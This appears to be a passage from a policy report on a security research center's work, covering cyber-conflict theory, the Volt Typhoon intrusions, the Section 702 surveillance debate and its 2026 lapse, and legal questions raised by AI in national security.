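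The clearest case of restraint came from diplomacy. The Obama administration publicized Chinese commercial hacking and threatened sanctions, and the two countries reached an agreement in 2015. Martin, in *Typhoons in Cyberspace*, credits the agreement with several years of relative quiet. Ferren, in *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat*, counts it among the American red lines that did not hold. Both can be right, since the lull was real but temporary. The lull also depended on economic pressure, which neither theory emphasizes.

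A smaller episode shows how signals can work, and how a fight can start without them. The FBI seized a network of hijacked devices from a Chinese contractor, which attacked the FBI's servers and took the devices back. In The Record's *NSA: Volt Typhoon was 'not successful'*, an FBI official described the weekend of fighting that followed. The contractor apparently did not know whom it was fighting. When the FBI put its own name on a web page, the hackers destroyed their own infrastructure. In a serious crisis, a mistake like that could be much more dangerous. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) conclude in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, another article in the special issue, that the risk that cyber operations will cause accidental escalation between China and the United States "cannot be dismissed".

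The third disagreement is about sabotage. Rovner includes it in an intelligence contest, while Warner argues that intelligence always serves some other purpose, such as war or diplomacy. The peacetime record supports Rovner, since known sabotage has been infrequent and mostly deniable, as at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The evidence from war fits his view less well. According to Ferren, cyber operations in Ukraine were most valuable when commanders combined them with missile strikes and electronic warfare, and Cyber Command reportedly helped special forces reach Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

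Wilde, writing for Carnegie, draws another lesson from Ukraine, that attacks on civilian infrastructure result from an intelligence contest and are largely inevitable and recoverable, so governments should concentrate on recovery. Whether sabotage counts as spying or war seems to depend on the plan it serves. That test is sensible but hard to apply to an intruder who has not yet done anything.

### Volt Typhoon

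Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American infrastructure. Microsoft and the US government's closest intelligence partners exposed it in May 2023. The fullest official account is CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), written with the NSA, the FBI and allied governments. The group had entered communications, energy, transportation and water organizations, including some on Guam, and kept access to some networks for at least five years. China denies involvement.

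The hackers usually got in through a flaw in a router, firewall or similar device. They then stole administrators' passwords and moved through the network using legitimate accounts and built-in tools, a technique called "living off the land" that leaves little for antivirus software to find. After that they did little except return for new passwords. In one case they probably copied the main password database from three servers over four years. In another they reached a control system for physical machinery and could have moved on to a second.

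CISA and its partners concluded that this pattern was "not consistent with traditional cyber espionage". They had high confidence that the group was pre-positioning, or securing access in advance so that it could disrupt services during a crisis or war. Their case is strong, because a spy would normally take more data and have little reason to want a water utility's controls. But their conclusion is still an inference about the group's intentions, since the hackers had not disrupted anything.

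Neither side of the 2020 debate can easily claim Volt Typhoon as support. Rovner noted in 2019 that rivals were already preparing the ground on each other's networks, which he treated as a hedge against an uncertain future. But his fifth element is about collecting information, not gaining access to shut off the water. On the other side, Peterson, in *All Sides Accept Some Level Of Compromise Of Critical Infrastructure*, calls Volt Typhoon a great example of the theory behind persistent engagement. The group did take access and keep it without the victims noticing. However, Fischerkeller and Harknett had said that a fait accompli is about gains now rather than leverage for later, and most of the value of this access lies in the future.

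A third reading, that Volt Typhoon was preparing for a possible war, fits better. *A Tale of Two Typhoons* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2025) classifies it this way, and classifies Salt Typhoon, which broke into American telephone companies to spy on officials, as espionage. Martin, who also contributed to Chesney and Smeets's book, likewise calls Volt Typhoon a military operation. Usage still varies, though, and *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) describes Volt Typhoon as an espionage campaign that analysts believe was preparing to disrupt vital services.

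Accounts of how Volt Typhoon has fared since 2024 differ. In mid-2025 Kristina Walter, a senior NSA official, said that the hackers had "really failed" to stay hidden in American networks and that exposure had forced China to rethink its approach. Early the next year, The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* reported that Dragos, an industrial security company, had found the group active throughout 2025. Dragos's chief executive, Rob Lee, said that investigators would never find some of the compromised sites. Dragos sells protection against such attacks, and Walter was defending her agency's record, so both had reasons to present the facts as they did.

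Evidence from October 2026 supports Dragos's point about persistence and Walter's about inconvenience. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* that Volt Typhoon had run a new network for three years. Loupia (2026) reported in *Pendant trois ans, des pirates chinois ont utilisé des routeurs piratés* that the network passed traffic through hijacked home and small-office routers toward telecom operators and military contractors. Each chain of routers lasted only a few hours. American pressure seems to have made the hackers rebuild and work more carefully, but it did not stop them.

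Dragos also found the group handling operational devices directly and stealing sensor data. Until then, the lack of data theft had been one reason to think the group was not spying. But a saboteur would need this kind of data, so the theft does not make espionage much more likely.

Some future events would be better evidence. Rovner's account will look stronger if the hackers only take information for years. Attacks on ports and bases at the start of a war would support Lonergan and Poznansky. If fear of blackouts made Washington hesitate over Taiwan before any systems had failed, China would have made a strategic gain without fighting, much as Fischerkeller and Harknett would expect. Their idea of agreed competition would gain support if the hackers left civilian utilities alone after repeated exposure. The hackers have not done so yet; DiMolfetta's sources said the newer campaign had affected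 utilities as well as Energy Department facilities.

### Consequences for policy

If cyber conflict is mostly spying, governments should focus on counterintelligence and recovery, and accept that they will never win outright. On this view, retaliating for ordinary espionage makes little sense, because the United States gains a great deal from its own espionage. Chesney and Smeets add that new international rules would be less necessary, since spies have long had unwritten ones.

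Persistent engagement requires constant operations in foreign networks, quick approval for them, publication of captured malware and close work with companies. Its supporters can point to operations that disrupted Islamic State propaganda and Russian election interference. Ferren argues that against China, American operators struggle to get access, and a large system of contractors can replace what they destroy. Peacetime disruption also occupies people who should be preparing for a real war. These are good reasons not to rely on disruption, but weaker reasons not to use it to buy time.

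Lonergan and Poznansky recommend responding to Volt Typhoon mainly by deterring war with China, since the hackers are unlikely to use their access without a crisis or conflict. Once fighting had begun, threats would probably not protect military targets, so those targets need backups. Threats might protect civilian services, but the United States would have to make those threats credible before the fighting, which is difficult with weapons that depend on secrecy.

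AI could strengthen the case that cyber gains accumulate. The skilled work that each intrusion takes has limited deception, but software agents that can do this work would let a state attack many more targets at once. In an early example, which is on the Texas clinic's reading list, AI largely carried out an espionage campaign. Ferren notes that AI helps defenders too. Healey and Snyder think more powerful attacks make a cyber version of nuclear deterrence slightly more plausible, though still unlikely to bring stability soon.

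Better defense would help on any of these readings, but it is hardest to provide for the small organizations that Volt Typhoon has often hacked, which supply essential services to larger ones. Lee thinks the biggest electricity companies can find and remove the hackers, but many water utilities never will. Even with help from the Texas clinic, a small city is unlikely to uncover an intruder who uses real passwords and the city's own software.

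## Surveillance, artificial intelligence and national security law

The US government can sometimes learn of such an intruder by intercepting foreign communications, without inspecting the victim's network. Klein worked on the law governing such interceptions before he came to Austin. Under him, the center's technology work has expanded from cybersecurity to include surveillance and AI.

The Strauss Center's *Technology, Security, and Global Affairs* describes a program on how governments use new technologies to gather intelligence, influence social media and prevent extremism, and how those policies affect American alliances. The description gives no start date, but the program was running by fall 2023, when the center was publicizing articles by the program's fellows, including one about a Chinese ban on drone exports that took effect that September.

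An early project was *Safe and Free*, a series of papers on the surveillance laws, institutions and safeguards of ten democracies, which the center launched in 2023. Klein introduced it by pointing to the reforms democracies had passed since Snowden's disclosures. Germany, for example, gave its main foreign intelligence agency a statutory charter. Thorsten Wetzling's paper on Germany cites a 2020 report that the agency was copying 1.2 trillion internet connections a day at one exchange in Frankfurt.

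Klein has used the number of connections copied in Frankfurt to argue that every serious intelligence power collects from the internet infrastructure on its own soil, and that the United States could hardly be an exception. The comparison is fair, but it has little bearing on the American dispute, which is mostly about what officials may do with their own citizens' messages after collection.

The center has also studied surveillance by authoritarian states. In July 2025 Klein, Greitens and senior fellow Rana Siu Inboden released a report on China's export of surveillance technology and other means of political control. In an October 2026 report, the Asia program and the Intelligence Studies Project documented Chinese construction of police training facilities in Nepal, Costa Rica, Samoa and Uzbekistan.

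### Section 702 and the searches for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allows the government to collect, inside the United States, the communications of foreigners abroad. Under the rest of FISA, the government must generally show a special court probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains how Section 702, enacted in 2008, replaced that step. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification with procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching the communications collected. The court reviews the procedures and can approve them for up to a year. Intelligence agencies then choose the targets themselves and direct American communications companies to hand over the communications.

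Section 702 surveillance had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Americans may not legally be targeted, but when an American emails a target, the message enters the database too. The FBI does not need a warrant to search its share of the database for that person's name or address, which lawyers call a US-person query.

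In his January testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, *Review and Reform*, Klein (2026) said Section 702 was probably the government's most valuable authority for collecting intelligence and asked Congress to make it permanent. He cited the intelligence agencies' own figure that 60 percent of the articles in the president's daily briefing in 2023 contained information the NSA had obtained through Section 702. That figure shows how often the agencies used the material, not how much they would have missed without it, though a marginal program would be unlikely to reach 60 percent.

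Klein opposes requiring a court order for US-person queries, mainly because agents need to make them before they have probable cause. In *Questions for the Record*, written answers submitted after the hearing, Klein (2026) imagined an informant telling the FBI about a young man who talks fervently about the Islamic State and shares videos about buying weapons. The agent can open an inquiry but does not have probable cause. If the database shows that the man has been in touch with a recruiter overseas, the lead becomes urgent, but under a warrant rule the agent could not run the query.

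His real examples are reasonably good. Before the 2009 Fort Hood shooting, the government had collected the gunman's emails to a terrorist cleric, and an official review found that investigators had erred by not searching for replies. In 2024 the FBI disclosed that a US-person query had linked someone in the United States to a foreign terrorist group. The suspect had acquired the means for an attack and picked targets, and the FBI stopped the plot within weeks of the search.

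Klein adds that the loss of privacy is modest. The FBI receives data on only about 3 percent of the targets, and many of the Americans it searches for are victims of hacking or espionage whom it wants to warn.

Civil-liberties critics object that the government avoids a warrant by targeting people who have no rights under the Fourth Amendment, and then reads the messages of people who do. Representative Zoe Lofgren, interviewed by Laperruque (2026) in *Rep. Zoe Lofgren on FISA, Surveillance and the Fourth Amendment*, is concerned that the 702 database holds the content of Americans' calls and emails, though she does not want to abolish 702. Goitein (2026), who testified for the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, at the same hearing as Klein, stressed in *Review and Reform* that Congress passed the law to address foreign threats. The Electronic Frontier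 Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, went further than Lofgren and opposed renewing the law without a warrant requirement.

In January 2025 a federal judge in New York partly agreed with the critics, holding in *United States v. Hasbajrami* that these searches can require a warrant even though the government already has the data. Klein replies that a query collects no new data, and that nobody regains a reasonable expectation of privacy in an email that an intelligence officer has lawfully intercepted and read. That is persuasive for messages an officer has read. But with some 350,000 targets, there are presumably a great many messages that nobody in the government has seen until a search turns them up. Most courts have so far sided with the government.

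A compromise might require a warrant except in emergencies or when victims consent. Those exceptions would cover several of Klein's examples but would not help the agent with the vague tip. When Senator Charles Grassley asked what could soften a warrant rule, Klein suggested exempting all investigations related to national security. But the 2024 law that last renewed 702 already bars US-person queries unrelated to national security, so under his exemption almost no queries would need a warrant.

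The 2024 law also required a written justification for each query, a Justice Department audit within 180 days, and approval from the FBI's deputy director for the most politically sensitive queries. The department's inspector general reported in October 2025 that the FBI had adopted all the search reforms and that improper searches had fallen substantially. According to official counts, FBI queries about US persons fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Klein credits much of the decline to earlier restrictions that the attorney general and the court imposed.

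A clean audit in 2025 does not guarantee compliance in 2026. A letter sent to Grassley a week after the hearing and published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) urged the committee to question executive branch witnesses about their use of 702 before considering renewal. Senator Amy Klobuchar asked Klein whether the current administration was following the rules, given how many senior FBI officials it had removed. Klein cited the inspector general but said that, as a private citizen, he could not otherwise assess this. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, later accused the administration of misusing 702 and illegally concealing a court's criticism.

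Klein agrees with the critics on some matters. He told the senators that the executive branch has no inherent power to control who attends the surveillance court, and he wants Congress to remove the obstacles the Justice Department has created for members who try to observe it. He also favors regulating companies that sell Americans' personal data, whoever the buyer is, though he opposes an outright ban on government purchases.

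### A law that lapsed while the surveillance continued

Congress postponed Section 702's April 20, 2026 expiration, then let the law lapse on June 12. The final obstacle was President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and political ally, as acting director of national intelligence, more than any dispute over warrants. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, writes that Democratic support collapsed as a result. Some Republican leaders were uneasy about the choice too. McDaniel (2026) reported that both chambers tried and failed to pass an extension that week and then left Washington.

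Klein had rightly told senators a few months earlier that an expiry date created a risk of 702 lapsing "for reasons unrelated to the merits of the program". The best argument for an expiry date is that it forced Congress to reopen the law, which led to the 2024 safeguards that Klein praises. He concedes that renewal votes have been useful but thinks Congress could find other ways to review the program.

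The lapse has not stopped collection. The surveillance court approved the latest certifications on March 17, 2026, as the Brennan Center for Justice points out, and the law keeps them in force for their full year. Companies must still comply and remain protected from lawsuits. A company could challenge its orders, but in 2008 the court upheld its power to enforce similar orders after an earlier surveillance law expired.

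Klein had warned that letting 702 expire would be "an unparalleled strategic blunder", and in June he called the lapse "an untested experiment", according to the Strauss Center's *FISA Section 702 Lapses in Congress*. The lapse will not have its main effects until March 17, 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order, with probable cause, for each target. It could not plausibly get hundreds of thousands of these orders, and many foreigners with useful information would not qualify as targets because they are not agents of a foreign power. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to prepare other ways of collecting the intelligence, including an executive order if necessary.

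In November the administration asked Congress to restore the law. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported that Senator Mike Rounds planned to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill before the new Congress, with its Democratic majorities, takes office. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wants to act before then because he expects next year's version to be "a very different 702". More than 25 civil society groups joined EFF in opposing this use of the defense bill. As of November 18, negotiators had not agreed on whether to include 702 in the bill.

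In October 2026 the Strauss Center announced that Senate Majority Leader John Thune had appointed Klein to the FISA Reform Commission, which by statute must propose changes to the law. That fall Klein and a US senator publicly urged Congress to renew Section 702. The commission would be most useful if it could establish facts that outsiders cannot, such as how often a search for an American has revealed a threat that agents would otherwise have missed.

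### Language models and government secrets

The court's March order is still secret, although the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked in April for its release within 15 days. Declassification is slow partly because people have to read each document and decide what could do harm if released. Klein has proposed research on whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could speed this up, and whether they could also help adversaries infer secrets from public material.

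A reviewer traditionally asks whether a passage reveals anything sensitive, perhaps in combination with a few other known documents. If an adversary's model can compare the passage with millions of documents, a seemingly harmless detail about a budget or a travel schedule may reveal a program. Faster release would also give that model more documents to compare. An agency could test whether its own model can make the inference before releasing anything, but a better model might succeed where the agency's failed.

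In spring 2025 Klein first taught his course on AI and national security, which covers what advances in AI mean for US law and policy. Students can also work on such problems through the center's Technology and National Security Research Partnership, which combines law and political science with engineering and the natural sciences. In March 2025 students in the partnership briefed NSA director General Timothy Haugh on their research.

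### Old law or new duties for AI

People connected with the center were writing about AI well before the course existed. In 2018 and 2019, Chesney and Danielle Citron, a privacy scholar, published some of the first legal work on deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings made with AI. They worried that deepfakes would be used for blackmail and sexual abuse, and that one might be released too close to an election for anyone to disprove it. They also predicted that as the public learned about fakes, guilty people would find it easier to dismiss genuine recordings, which they called the "liar's dividend".

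Chesney and Citron did not think existing law was enough. Defamation and fraud claims help only if the victim can find the person responsible, who may be anonymous or abroad. They doubted that a general ban would be wise, since it would also cover satire and art. They suggested instead that online platforms should keep their legal immunity for users' posts only if they took reasonable steps against abuse. One objection is that platforms would remove lawful material to be safe. Congress eventually passed a narrower measure, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025. It criminalized publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request.

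In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, who was back within days. Chinmayi Sharma, a cybersecurity and technology fellow at the center, argued in Lawfare that the episode discredited the idea that AI companies could regulate themselves. She drew on the history of cybersecurity, where "it doesn't pay to slow down development in the interest of secure design". In a second article she proposed making AI engineering a profession with its own standards and licenses, like medicine and law.

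A license could give engineers some power to resist an employer, because the risk of losing it would give them a reason to refuse unsafe work. But executives usually decide when to release a product, and they would not need a license. An examining board would also have to define what a competent AI engineer knows, in a field where the answer changes every few months. The precedent in software is discouraging. The national body that writes American engineering exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after 81 people had taken it. Few employers required that license, so the low turnout is weaker evidence about a compulsory one.

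Another of Sharma's proposals, on software security, avoids some of these problems. She argued that makers should be liable for defective products. A defect is easier for a victim to prove than negligence, and the cost falls on the company that chose to ship the product. For AI, this approach looks more promising than licensing, though courts would still have to decide what counts as a defect in a system whose output varies.

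Megan Ezekannagha, a national security law fellow at the center, is more satisfied with existing law, at least for one military use of AI. Her two-part article for the Lieber Institute at West Point, published in April 2026, is about counterfire, which means finding and hitting enemy artillery that is firing. AI can shorten the time between detecting a gun and firing back. In a passage quoted by the Strauss Center, she argues that the new systems "do not change what the law demands", and that armies that use them properly may comply with it better because they can check targets faster and with less uncertainty.

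Counterfire is a favorable case for this argument because a gun that has just fired is clearly a military target, and a quick response is more likely to arrive before the crew drives off and leaves only civilians in the area. But the law also requires commanders to weigh expected harm to civilians and to take feasible precautions. A sensor that locates the gun may not detect a family sheltering next door. Officers who have only a few seconds to approve each of a machine's recommendations may come to approve them out of habit.

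So a critic could accept everything Ezekannagha says about the rules and still want new duties to test the systems, keep records and give officers enough time to object. Useful evidence would include how often crews hit the wrong target with and without AI, and how often officers overrule the system.

Compliance with a rule is also much harder to prove for nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. In a 2026 interview, Greitens asked Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, whether anyone could verify such promises. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos but not to tell what software a command center runs, and no nuclear power is likely to let a rival inspect it. Even an inspector who got in and found a human with a key might not know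 how much that person relied on a machine's warning.

A public commitment not to let software start a nuclear war can be worth making even if no one can verify it. Each country has its own reasons to keep such a commitment, and making it public helps officials who want to resist automating the decision. It is a poor basis for trusting a rival in a crisis, though. A country that keeps the launch decision under human control can also still use AI elsewhere in the system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* describes an April 2025 workshop in Washington where sixty officials, engineers and civil society experts discussed how to integrate AI safely into nuclear command, control and communications.

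There is still little evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether existing law is enough. In early 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, was in a standoff with the AI company Anthropic over restrictions on military use of AI. *The Pentagon and Silicon Valley* (2026), an event notice from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, links the dispute to wider concern over the terms on which the military gets access to AI tools. Those who trust existing law can say that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide which lawful uses to allow. Those who want new duties can answer that a contractual limit lasts only until one side gives way, and that Congress should settle the most important limits. The standoff does not show that either side is right, because the dispute was over who sets the limits, not over a failure of existing law.

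The FBI's searches are better evidence that procedural duties can change what an agency does, although they did not involve AI. Searches for Americans fell by about 95 percent on the official count between 2022 and 2024, after the attorney general, the court and Congress added specific requirements, while the Fourth Amendment stayed the same. Such duties probably work best where someone outside the unit can count the results, which would be practical for artillery recommendations but very hard for a rival's nuclear command.

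In fall 2026 the Strauss Center and CNAS hosted a workshop in Washington on AI and national security. They do not appear to have published a list of participants or any findings.
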